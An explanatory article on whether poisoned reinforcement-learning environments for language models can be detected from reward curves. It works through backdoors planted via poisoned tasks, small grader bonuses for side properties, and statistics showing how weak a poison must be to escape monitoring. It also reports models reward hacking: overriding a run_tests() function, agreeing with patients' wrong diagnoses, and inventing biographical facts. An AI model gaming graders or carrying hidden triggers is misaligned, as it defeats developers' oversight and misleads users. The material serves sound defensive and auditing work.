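# Which poisoned training environments leave no trace in reward curves

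## Reward curves and poisoned training environments

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can write and follow instructions, mostly for work that a program can score, such as a calculation, a bug fix or a filled-in spreadsheet. The tasks and scoring programs come in packages called environments, many of which developers buy from outside suppliers. A poisoned environment rewards something its buyer does not want. A buyer might look for the poison in the reward curve, a plot of the average score over training. Some poisons move that curve far less than ordinary noise does.

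### One task and eight rollouts

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the environment industry for the research organization Epoch AI, describe a task as a prompt plus a grader. The grader is the program or model that scores an attempt, for example by running tests on code, comparing an answer with a stored one, or using a second language model with a list of criteria. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The word "environment" has no settled meaning in the industry. In the broad sense, it covers a set of tasks, the setting in which the model attempts them (such as a code repository or a copy of a booking website), and the grader.

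Suppose a task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 47, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, minus the 6 multiples of 15 that are in both groups. The model attempts the task eight times, and these rollouts differ because it picks its words partly at random. Three of them end in 47. Four leave out the subtraction and end in 53, and one counts only the multiples of 3 and ends in 33. The grader compares each final answer with the stored 47 and gives a reward of 1 to the three correct rollouts and 0 to the other five.

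The average reward of the group is 3/8, or 0.375. Training then computes an advantage for each rollout, which determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout's behavior. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, or +0.625 for each right rollout and −0.375 for each wrong one. (GRPO, the best-known method of this family, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) The update then changes the model's weights to make the text of the three right rollouts slightly more probable and the text of the five wrong ones slightly less. If all eight rollouts had reached 47, or none had, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task in that step.

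This update applies the same +0.625 to every word of a successful rollout and contains no reference to multiples of 15, so anything else the three successful rollouts had in common also becomes more probable. If all three opened with "Certainly", the model would open with it slightly more often afterwards. Over thousands of tasks such accidents mostly cancel, since wrong answers open that way about as often as right ones, but they don't cancel if the grader itself rewards the word. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

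### What a reward curve plots

A real training step handles many tasks at once. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) reports a batch of 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts per step. The run's reward curve plots the average reward across all rollouts at each step. The same rewards can also be averaged separately for each environment or task.

A reward curve drawn at a finer level averages fewer rollouts at each point. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 environments and averaged the reward for each environment at each step. Their batches started at 200 tasks and reached 900, with 16 rollouts per task, so an even split would give each environment about 22 rollouts per step at first and about 98 at the largest batch size. The actual split was uneven because their sampler drew more often from environments whose reward curves were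 rising or falling than from those whose curves were flat. To measure that movement, they smoothed the changes in reward over a horizon of roughly 140 steps, in a run of 200. They had fitted the smoothing to predict the next reward in trial runs, so the long horizon suggests that a single step's average carries little information.

A single task gets too few visits to form much of a reward curve. The run used 30,509 different tasks out of the 2.2 million available, and the batch sizes imply an average of one to six visits to each. Zarov and colleagues considered most tasks' visits too few for estimating a trend, and prioritized tasks by how much the rewards differed within a visit. In the maths task above, if the model's true chance of success stays at 3/8, the number of right answers in eight rollouts still varies with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Two or four successes on the next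 visit would therefore not indicate a change in the model's chance of success.

Engineers watch these curves because they need little extra computation (training has to compute the rewards anyway) and because large failures tend to appear in them. A flat curve can mean that the tasks are too hard or that a grader has stopped working. A sudden climb in one environment can mean that the model is collecting the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

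But the average also depends on things other than skill. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), engineers at Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, changed the mixture of tasks five times during training and added a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through. They also subtracted a penalty for long answers. Zarov and colleagues deducted points for malformed tool calls. Xiaomi's team filters out groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, so an average over the remaining groups describes a selected set of tasks. Each of these choices can move a reward curve even if the model's capability stays the same.

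A rising reward curve also doesn't guarantee a better model. In *LegoEnv* (2026), which builds environments by recombining modules, a 27-billion-parameter model's training reward kept rising after its pass rate in evaluation, the share of attempts that the grader accepts, had flattened. Reflection's engineers therefore tracked scores on a fixed set of benchmarks whose tasks they had kept out of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a trusted measure of the intended reward alongside the training reward. This is good advice against reward hacking, but it helps less against a poison that leaves the intended skill intact, because the trusted measure still rises as expected.

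### Who builds environments, and what buyers check

Barber and Denain found that specialist startups, AI developers' own teams, and older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, all build environments. Some software companies probably help to build environments around their own products. The suppliers are also buying one another. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported one such purchase in July.

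The interviewees mostly quoted prices between $200 and $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can reach $300,000. Exclusive access to an environment costs four or five times the ordinary price, so many environments are sold to several customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* counts dozens of vendors and cites reports that Chinese laboratories buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because another laboratory has already found the faults in them. Sharing environments spreads the work of finding bugs, but it would also carry an undetected poison into several companies' models.

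Ordinary faults are common in training environments. ChinaTalk mentions buggy copies of applications and grading rubrics that reward the wrong behavior. Zarov and colleagues had trouble with nearly all the openly published environments they used, including reward hacking, incomplete instructions and missing reference solutions. Buyers know about these problems. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently put robustness against reward hacking first among their criteria, and one called it the minimum, because a high reward has to mean that the model solved the task.

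Several interviewees wanted tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, since a task that the model never solves may be impossible. One might retire a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%.

Reflection gives an unusually detailed account of a buyer's own checks. The company gathered several million tasks from open sources, vendors and its own pipelines, and kept nearly one million. It judged quality by whether the reward was free of noise, meaning that the grader rewards only real solutions and always gives the same reward for the same answer. For software tasks, judge models examined the problem statement, the reference solution and the tests for leaked answers and superficial checks. During training, another judge reviewed the software and terminal rollouts that had passed the grader, and removed the correctness score from any that showed reward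 hacking. The engineers also removed tasks when new hacks were found.

These checks would catch a good deal of crude tampering, but they mainly target reward that a model collects without doing the work. A poisoned grader could reward only correct solutions, but give very slightly more reward to those that contain a certain word. It would give the same answer the same reward every time, its pass rates would look healthy, and a judge looking for cheating would find none. An engineer who read the grader's code line by line would see the extra reward, and someone who looked closely at the individual rewards might too, but pass rates and hacking rubrics aren't designed to reveal it.

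### Two kinds of poison

One kind of poison makes a model do what the poisoner wants when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call the planted behavior a backdoor. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted one by adding a small number of poisoned tasks to ordinary maths, science and code training. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind of training described above.) The resulting models complied with harmful requests far more often when the trigger was present. Without it, their safety behavior stayed close to that of models trained on clean data. The researchers changed the tasks but not the grader's program, so a buyer who audited only the grader would have found no alteration.

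The other kind of poisoned environment needs no trigger. It rewards a side property, a feature of the answer separate from whether the model solved the task, such as a favorite word or a flattering tone. The property can appear in any answer, in any environment, for any user. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which wrong answers passed the grader if they contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Poison that strong destroys the skill the buyer paid for, so any test of that skill exposes it. A small bonus on top of an accurate grade is harder for a monitor to detect, because the model keeps solving tasks while it picks up the habit.

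Backdoors and side properties can both have little effect on the average reward. A backdoor can earn a large reward, but only in the few rollouts that come from poisoned tasks and contain the trigger. A side property may appear in a large share of rollouts but earn almost nothing in each. How visible either is depends roughly on how often the behavior is rewarded multiplied by how much reward it earns each time.

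The rewards, and therefore the reward curves, would be the same whether a supplier planted the extra reward on purpose or an employee of the developer wrote a careless scoring rule.

### What "no statistical signature" means

A poisoned run has no statistical signature when a given statistic, computed from a given number of rollouts and compared with a given reference, cannot separate it from a clean run. Any claim that a run has no signature must specify the statistic, the number of rollouts and the reference, because changing any one of them may change the result even if the poison stays the same.

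Suppose the grader in the maths task gives 1.02 instead of 1 for a right answer that contains a certain word, and one of the three right rollouts contains it. The group's average reward rises from 0.375 to 0.3775. One more right answer would have raised it by 0.125, fifty times as much, so the average over eight rollouts cannot reveal the bonus. An average over 25,000 rollouts varies much less and might reveal it. The share of answers that contain the word could also rise from almost none to most over a few hundred steps, which would be plain to anyone who tracked it. If the supplier has stated that the grader gives only 0 or 1, a single logged reward of 1.02 shows that the statement is false.

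Guo and colleagues' published experiment shows the same dependence. The backdoored models scored about as well as the clean ones on general benchmarks, but the two groups differed widely on harmful requests that carried the trigger. The backdoor therefore left no signature in the benchmark scores, and a buyer can run the test that reveals it only after learning or guessing the trigger.

Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that none exists. In *LegoEnv*, every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) scored above the starting model, and each won more tasks than it lost in a direct comparison, but the margins were not significant at the 5% level. The improvement may well have been real, with too few tasks available to establish it. A poison's effect on a reward curve can likewise be real without being statistically significant.

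The reference is often the hardest of the three to obtain. Researchers can train a clean twin of their poisoned model and compare the two curves. A commercial buyer does not know which environment to leave out of the twin, and a large run is expensive. Xiaomi's team spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the bigger of its two models. A single twin also would not show how much clean runs vary. Most buyers can compare a curve only with the earlier part of the same run, which had a different mixture of tasks and a less capable model, or with the curves of other environments, which may come from the same supplier.

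## How large a shift must be before a reward curve shows it

How far a poison moves the average reward depends on four numbers. The poison fraction, f, is the share of all rollouts that come from poisoned tasks. The trigger frequency, q, is the share of those rollouts in which the trigger is present. When it is, the model shows the planted behavior with some probability h, its uptake, and the grader then pays a bonus, b, on top of whatever the rollout would have earned anyway. The poison therefore adds f × q × b × h to the average. A model may show the behavior now and then before training starts, so only the growth in uptake moves the curve:

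shift = f × q × b × (final uptake − initial uptake)

A side property that needs no trigger has q = 1. If only correct answers can earn the bonus, as with the extra 0.02 in the maths task, b is the bonus multiplied by the pass rate. The formula also assumes that the planted behavior doesn't affect the model's ordinary skill. A poison that made the model worse at its tasks would also lower the curve.

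If no factor exceeds 1, the product is at most the smallest factor. If 2% of rollouts come from poisoned tasks, the poison can raise the average reward by at most 0.02, even if the model learns the behavior perfectly. That is 2 points, where a point is a hundredth of the reward for a correct answer. Because f is the fraction of rollouts that are poisoned, a run ten times as large can contain ten times as many poisoned rollouts with the same shift in average reward.

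### Noise in a single step

The average reward over one training step varies by chance because the model attempts a limited number of tasks a limited number of times. With n independent pass/fail rollouts and a true pass rate p, the standard error (the typical gap between the measured pass rate and the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/n). A batch of 256 tasks with eight rollouts each has 2,048 rollouts, so its standard error is 1.1 percentage points at a 50% pass rate. In *SD-Search*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with similar batches of 256 questions with five rollouts each.

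Rollouts of the same task aren't independent, though. An easy task tends to produce eight passes and a hard one eight failures, so the eighth result adds little to the first seven. Let ρ be the correlation between two rewards from the same task, and σ² the variance of a single reward. The sum of G rewards then has G variance terms, each worth σ², and G(G − 1) covariance terms, each worth ρσ². Dividing by G² gives the variance of the task's average:

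σ²/G × (1 + (G − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (G − 1)ρ the design effect. It equals 1 for independent rollouts and G for identical ones. With G = 8 rollouts and ρ = 0.5, it is 4.5. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so it rises from 1.1 to 2.3 points, and the 2,048 rollouts carry as much information as 455 independent ones.

A ρ of 0.5 is not extreme. A batch would have about that value if half its tasks had a pass rate of 15% and the other half 85%. ρ may be higher late in training. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems until every rollout passed on about 75% of the tasks and none passed on about 5%. If the remaining fifth had pass rates of 50%, ρ would be about 0.6.

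In other kinds of repeated sampling, measured values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.26 among 20 answers to the same prompt, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports values between 0.50 and 0.93 when the same model rated the same item ten times. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a ρ of 0.1 with 25 answers per group cuts the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of answers.

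Extra rollouts per task do little to reduce the standard error when rollouts on the same task are correlated. With correlation ρ, a task's G rollouts are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent rollouts, however large G is. At ρ = 0.5, that limit is two. Xiaomi's batch of 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each has a standard error of 0.3 points if the rollouts are independent, and 0.9 if ρ is 0.5.

Most of this noise comes from the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the chance variation in a model's answers to a given question from the variation due to which questions were drawn. In the batch of 256 tasks with ρ = 0.5, the answers contribute about 0.8 points and the draw of tasks about 2.2 (their squares add up to the square of 2.3). A monitor who gives the model the same tasks early and late in the run can remove much of the noise from the draw. An ordinary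 reward curve still contains that noise because each step uses different tasks.

A monitor with access to the individual rewards also doesn't have to guess ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that takes each pair of results from the same group, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, and adds these products to the square of the simple standard error. If the results within a group agree closely, the products are large and the error bar widens.

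### Two poisons against a known baseline

A shift has to exceed its standard error by some margin before a monitor can tell it from chance. The usual convention allows a false alarm in 5% of clean comparisons, which puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors. It also asks for an 80% chance of catching a real shift, and for that the true shift must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. The total, about 2.8 standard errors, is the minimum detectable shift. To find a given shift against a baseline that the monitor knows exactly, the number of independent rollouts has to be

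n = 2.8² × p(1 − p) / shift²

Because the shift is squared, halving it quadruples the rollouts needed to detect it. The table applies both formulas to two hypothetical poisons at a pass rate of 50%.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction (f) | 2% | 1% |
| Trigger frequency (q) | 100% | 10% |
| Bonus (b) | 1 | 0.2 |
| Uptake, start to end | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| Shift in average reward | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |
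| Independent rollouts needed | about 10,000 | about 49 million |
| Steps of 2,048 rollouts | about 5 | about 24,000 |

In case A, every rollout on a poisoned task contains the trigger, and the planted behavior earns as much reward as a correct answer. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor with 200 poisoned tasks, which would be 2% of an evenly sampled set of 10,000. At that fraction, five steps' worth of independent rollouts would be enough to find the shift.

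The shift in case B is too small to see in practice, even though the model learns its backdoor more completely than in case A, going from never showing the behavior to always showing it. The average reward moves by only a fiftieth of a point because the trigger is rare and the bonus is small. Detecting that shift would take 49 million rollouts, or nearly 2,000 steps at Xiaomi's 25,000 rollouts per step, and the whole Avalon-M1 run lasted 200 steps. Correlation between rollouts of the same task raises the number needed. With eight rollouts per task and ρ = 0.5, it rises 4.5-fold in both cases, to about 45,000 for case A and 220 million for case B.

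### The missing baseline

These counts apply only if the monitor knows what the average reward would have been without the poison. If the monitor has to estimate it from a second sample of the same size, each sample needs twice as many rollouts, which is still practical for case A. But it is hard to find a second sample that differs from the suspect one only in the poison.

If the monitor uses the earlier part of the same run as its baseline, legitimate learning will also shift the average. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 school maths problems through a GRPO run, and the average success rate rose from 65.5% to 79.8%, about ten times the shift in case A. To detect poisoning during such a rise, a monitor would have to predict the effect of legitimate learning to within a fraction of a point.

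Two runs with identical settings can differ by more than case A's entire effect. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model twice for the same 200 steps, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes chance choices such as the sampling of words). Accuracy rose by 25.6 points in one run and 27.4 in the other, a difference of 1.8 points. The curves also had different shapes, as one peaked at step 150 and then lost 3.3 points, while the other was highest at the last step.

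Like Xiaomi's team, the researchers discarded groups in which every reward was equal. The number of remaining groups fell from 184 of 256 to 144 in one run and rose from 112 to 168 in the other, so even the selection of tasks left in the batch changed differently between the runs.

A buyer who trained clean reference runs would face the same variation. The between-run spread, s, is the standard deviation of those runs' results when only the seed changes. If a monitor compares one suspect run with the average of k clean runs, the difference has a standard deviation of s√(1 + 1/k) even when the suspect run is clean. With a spread of 1 point and three clean runs, that standard deviation is 1.15 points, and 2.8 times that is 3.2 points.

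Logging more rollouts wouldn't let the comparison detect a shift smaller than 3.2 points, because it would reduce the sampling error within each run but not the differences between runs. The comparison misses case A, which 10,000 independent rollouts would have revealed against a known baseline.

More clean runs help only a little, because the suspect run is still a single draw. Even with unlimited clean runs, the minimum detectable shift is 2.8 points. To detect a smaller shift, the buyer would have to repeat the suspect run as well. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the number of runs needed on each side as (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s²/shift², where s is the spread. With a 1-point spread, case A requires eight clean runs and eight with the suspect environments. At $2.6 million each, which is what Xiaomi's team spent on its larger model, those sixteen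 runs would cost about $42 million. Case B requires about 39,000 runs on each side.

The calculation so far also treats the spread as known. A buyer who has only three clean runs must estimate it from them and allow for the error in that estimate. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tests ways of giving feedback to AI code editors, allows for this error by taking its two multipliers from the t distribution, whose tails are wider for small samples. For three runs, the multipliers are 4.30 and 1.06 instead of 1.96 and 0.84. The minimum detectable shift between a suspect run and three clean ones with an estimated spread of 1 point then rises from 3.2 points to about 6.2.

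### How much repeated runs differ

Several papers from 2026 repeated their training runs, which helps show whether a spread of 1 point is realistic. Most did so to check that a new method's advantage over an older one wasn't due to luck. *The Illusion of Diversity*, *QLPO* and *Bringing Value Models Back* used three seeds each. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports three runs for each of two configurations, and Ma and colleagues used five seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained models on competitive programming with three seeds per setting. The last column of the table gives the minimum detectable shift when comparing one suspect run with three clean ones, again assuming the spread is known.

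| Source | Test score | Runs | Spread (points) | Minimum detectable shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 32B model | Programming benchmark | 3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B model | Programming benchmark | 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 2.3 to 3.2 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | Average of six maths benchmarks | 3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, 1.5B and 7B models | Average of six maths benchmarks | 3 | 0.46 and 0.44 | 1.5 and 1.4 |
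| *QLPO*, 7B and 3B models | Average of five benchmarks | 3 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 1.6 and 2.3 |
| Ma and colleagues, 3B model | Average of seven question-answering benchmarks | 5 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, 0.6B and 4B models | Average of four maths benchmarks | 3 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 2.9 and 0.6 |

(B stands for billion parameters. The spread for *Bringing Value Models Back* follows from its three published averages for GRPO, 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50.)

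Case A shifts the average by 1.4 points, which at the smaller spreads would be just above or just below the detection limit. On this evidence, I would not assume a well-funded buyer would miss it.

Three runs, however, give only a rough estimate of spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) trained a model on Greek material three times, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples instead of collecting rewards. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The estimated spread is 4.4 points, but its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. For any three runs, this interval extends from about half the estimate to about six times it.

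The 0.2-point spread in the table's last row may well be luck. The same three runs had spreads of 1.0 to 5.1 points on the four separate benchmarks, and if those scores had varied independently, their average would have had a spread of about 1.6. Verma reports a spread of about 5 points for runs on one or a few graphics processors, which implies that confirming a 2-point difference would take 99 runs on each side. Verma also warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run in place of the spread between runs, though a buyer with a single run can measure only the variation between checkpoints.

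All these figures concern test scores, which are themselves noisy. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated finished models 20 times each and found that changing only the evaluation seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The spread was largest on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. A training curve avoids much of this noise because it averages far more rollouts.

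Measurements of how much training reward itself varies between runs are harder to find. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) comes close by using three independent runs to set a margin of error for the level at which a fitted reward curve flattens out. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), which trained models to reason about images, two ordinary runs differed by 1.6 points on a test from the training domain and by 0.2 on the average of other tests. Training reward may therefore vary more than broad test averages, but two runs are too few to establish that.

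The image experiment also produced two different models with nearly the same training reward curve. One was trained with the ordinary method, and the other with noise added inside the model to make its rollouts more varied. The model trained with noise scored about a point higher on tests outside the training domain.

Some statistics separate two runs much better than the average does. Zheng and colleagues compared a grader that ran every test on a program with one that ran only the tests with short inputs, and so accepted many slow programs. The 32-billion-parameter models trained with them solved 61.6% and 61.7% of the benchmark. On its hard problems, the model from the lenient grader exceeded the time or memory limit in 17.3% of attempts, compared with 8.7% for the other model. The spread between seeds was about a point, so the models clearly differed in how often they exceeded the limits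 but not in solve rate.

Some measures of behavior vary more than accuracy does. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%, while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. The model kept reasoning in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Anyone monitoring training would need to know how much each statistic normally varies before treating a change in it as suspicious.

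### Splitting the curve by task

Averaging hides a poison by mixing rewards from poisoned tasks with those from clean tasks. If each task has its own curve, the shift on a poisoned task doesn't depend on the poison fraction. It equals q × b × (final uptake − initial uptake), which is 70 points in case A and 2 points in case B.

Case A's shift then takes very little data to detect. If a single task is visited twice, with eight rollouts each time, the early rollouts would earn about 1.6 rewards in total on average and the late ones about 7.2. That is a rise of 70 percentage points in the reward rate. The standard error of the difference is about 18 points, so the rise is roughly four standard errors.

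Case B remains difficult because finding a 2-point shift takes about 4,900 independent rollouts, far more than any one task receives. The monitor could pool all the poisoned tasks only if it knew which ones they were. The run would then have to log about 490,000 rollouts in total to supply those 4,900, a hundredth of the original 49 million.

Curves for whole environments show a shift of intermediate size. If one of 20 equally large environments contained all the poison, its curve would rise by 28 points in case A and 0.4 points in case B, because the clean tasks in that environment would still dilute the effect.

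Removing the dilution doesn't make a rise suspicious, because success rates on honest tasks rise too. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, the success rates on 55% of the problems varied by at least 25 points during training. Many went up and down more than once. Some of this movement must be sampling error, but half the problems ended at least 12.5 points from where they started.

Honest tasks can also go from complete failure to complete success. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026), ordinary GRPO training first solved a task at a median step of 163 and first succeeded on every rollout at a median step of 192. This can happen across much of the training set at once. In *Composition-RL*, the share of tasks on which every rollout passed rose from near zero to more than half within 50 steps.

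A poisoned task in case A would look much like these. Its curve would start low, climb and level off near the top, as a buyer hopes, so the rise would be easy to see but not odd. In case B, the shift in the overall average would be odd, but no one could measure it.

The number of honest tasks makes this worse. Suppose a run has 10,000 tasks, 200 of them poisoned as in case A, and 5% of the honest tasks also rise by 70 points. A filter for rises of that size would flag 490 honest tasks along with the 200 poisoned ones, so about seven in ten flagged tasks would be honest. An engineer could still read all 690, but would have to recognize the poison from the tasks themselves.

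Routine task filtering can also remove the evidence. The training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* permanently drops any task whose pass rate reaches 90%, because the model has little left to learn from it. Case A's tasks would reach that rate just as the backdoor became reliable, and would be dropped along with the honest tasks the model had mastered.

### Ten odd tasks among ten thousand

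A monitor may be able to detect that some tasks are odd without being able to tell which ones. Suppose each task's score is the gap between its observed and expected change in reward, divided by the standard error. On a clean run, the scores follow a bell curve around zero. If a few tasks are poisoned, their scores come from a bell curve centered higher, so the upper tail contains slightly more tasks than it would on a clean run.

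Donoho and Jin, in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out how far those few scores must deviate to be detectable. If there are n tasks and a share n^(−β) of them deviate by √(2r ln n) standard errors each, detection becomes possible when r exceeds a detection boundary that depends on β. The boundary is β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1. Below it, no test can reliably distinguish the scores from a clean set.

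With 10 deviating tasks among 10,000, the share is 0.001, which equals 10,000^(−0.75). So β is 0.75, the boundary value of r is 0.25, and the deviation at that boundary is √(2 × 0.25 × 9.21), or about 2.1 standard errors. Identifying an individual deviating task requires a larger deviation, since the largest of 10,000 honest scores is typically about 3.8.

A test called higher criticism reaches the boundary. It sets a series of cut-offs, counts the scores beyond each one, and compares each count with the number expected from clean tasks. The test statistic is the largest excess relative to chance variation. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) explains that, in the limit, higher criticism separates the two possibilities whenever the likelihood ratio test can, even though only the likelihood ratio test requires knowing how many tasks deviate and by how much.

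The boundary applies as the number of tasks grows without limit, and 10,000 tasks are too few for it to be a practical guide. At a cut-off of 3 standard errors, honest tasks alone would produce about 13 or 14 scores above the cut-off, give or take 4. Ten poisoned tasks that each deviate by 2.1 standard errors would add about two more, too few to notice given that variation. If they deviated by 4 standard errors, as case A's tasks do after two visits, a cut-off of 3.5 would catch about seven of them and only two or three honest tasks, which would be a clear excess.

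Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly. For example, a task with eight rollouts has only nine possible pass rates. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the detection boundary for a much wider class of distributions and shows that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions. But using higher criticism requires knowing the distribution of clean scores.

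To detect poisoned tasks from training curves, a monitor needs to know how much each honest task should have improved. If it expects no change, thousands of honest tasks will have large positive scores, and ten poisoned ones will not stand out. An otherwise identical run without the poisoned tasks could provide a better expectation for each task, but a task's progress also varies between clean runs, so the scores would have to account for that variation.

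## Two faults that reward curves do show: an open loophole and a random grader

Some faulty graders are much easier to notice than case B because the fault shows up in the rewards that developers already log. If a loophole works on every task in an environment, a rollout that would have failed can use it to get the same reward as a correct answer. The average reward then rises as more rollouts use the loophole, and their share can approach 100%. If a grader scores at random, the average reward stays flat however much the model changes.

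### A loophole in the tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a loophole into 992 programming exercises from LeetCode and trained Qwen3-4B on them. Besides testing countermeasures to reward hacking, they trained models without any. Each of the 400 training steps used 16 exercises, with 16 rollouts per exercise. A program earned 3 points for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling.

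The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's program defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real tests. Some replacements returned immediately without testing anything, and others printed a few values without checking them. The prompt did not suggest this trick, and it earned no more reward than a correct solution. Wong and colleagues trained the model with ten seeds, and in all ten runs the rollouts that exploited the loophole eventually outnumbered the correct ones.

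The model was solving about 35% of the exercises when the exploit began to spread. If every program compiles, honest attempts at that success rate average 1.55 points (0.35 × 3 + 0.5), while a program that replaces the tests gets 3.5. The reward can therefore more than double without any improvement in programming. The pass rate can rise by 65 points, from about 35% to 100%. With 256 rollouts per step and a correlation of 0.5 between rollouts of the same task, one step's pass rate has a standard error of about 9 points, so the rise would stand out even without smoothing.

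Wong and colleagues measured the model's real ability with the loophole disabled and found that it declined once the model had discovered the exploit. This is expected from the training method, because a program that replaces the tests gets the same reward whether or not it solves the exercise. Once all 16 rollouts of an exercise pass, every advantage is zero, so the update no longer favors working code.

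Only 60% of runs ended in reward hacking on an easier set of exercises, where the model could solve 49% before training instead of 20%. In those runs, the hacking began about 70 steps later on average than on the harder set. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference. The other 40% of runs had the same loophole, but their rewards came mainly from correct programs. A healthy reward curve can therefore show that a model isn't exploiting its grader much, but it can't show that the grader is sound.

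A loophole that gives less reward also raises the reward curve less. In a second environment, Qwen3-4B answered patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis. An answer that agreed with a physician's earned 1 point, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. Half the suggestions were wrong. The model gradually learned to go along with them, and ended up doing so about 23 percentage points more often than a model trained without the half credit. At half a point each, the extra answers could add at most about 0.12 to the average reward.

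In the third environment, the model wrote short biographies, and its total score was the sum of separate scores for detail, accuracy and writing quality. The model learned to pack in invented facts, which raised the total but lowered the accuracy score. In a case like this, a curve for each component would be more useful than a curve of the total, because it would show the drop in accuracy.

### The same loophole in 5% of a run

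Suppose one environment supplies 5% of the rollouts in a large run, and its pass rate climbs from 30% to 95% as the model learns an exploit. The run's average reward then rises by 0.05 × 65, or about 3.3 points. With three clean runs for comparison and a between-run spread of 1 point, the minimum detectable shift was 3.2 points, so this loophole would be barely detectable.

The environment's own curve shows the change clearly. A step of 2,048 rollouts contains about 102 from this environment, or about 13 tasks with eight rollouts each. Allowing for correlation within tasks, the standard error is about 10 points when the pass rate is 30% and 5 points when it is 95%. Even a single early step and a single late step therefore differ by about six standard errors.

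Whether the exploit is visible in the run's overall curve depends largely on how fast it spreads. If it takes over within a few steps, an engineer can compare the average reward in the ten steps before and after the change. The difference has a standard error of about 1 point, so a jump of 3.3 points would just stand out. If the exploit spreads over hundreds of steps, its effect is hard to distinguish from the legitimate improvement in the other 95% of rollouts.

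Slow spread may be more common. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) studied agents that played games, controlled simulated robots or moved through small grid worlds. Reward hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, over more than 200 episodes (an episode is one complete attempt). It appeared suddenly in 24% of cases, within 10 to 20 episodes, and came and went in 9%. These agents were not language models, so the proportions may not carry over.

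Filtering can also shrink the rise in the overall curve. Suppose that, before plotting the average, the developer discards every group whose eight rollouts all pass or all fail. When the exploited environment reaches a 95% pass rate, about two-thirds of its groups contain only passes and are discarded, assuming its tasks all have the same pass rate. The environment's curve still climbs from 32% to 85%, but it now makes up much less of the run's average. If the other environments stay at 50% and lose no groups, the run's curve moves by about 1.5 points instead of 3.3.

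A model can learn to solve a task honestly within a few dozen steps, so a steep rise in one environment doesn't prove cheating. Comparing easy and hard tasks can help, because honest training usually leaves the hardest tasks behind, while a loophole that works everywhere raises the reward on all of them. If even the hardest tasks reach 95% together, an engineer could run a few dozen of the accepted programs against tests that the model cannot overwrite.

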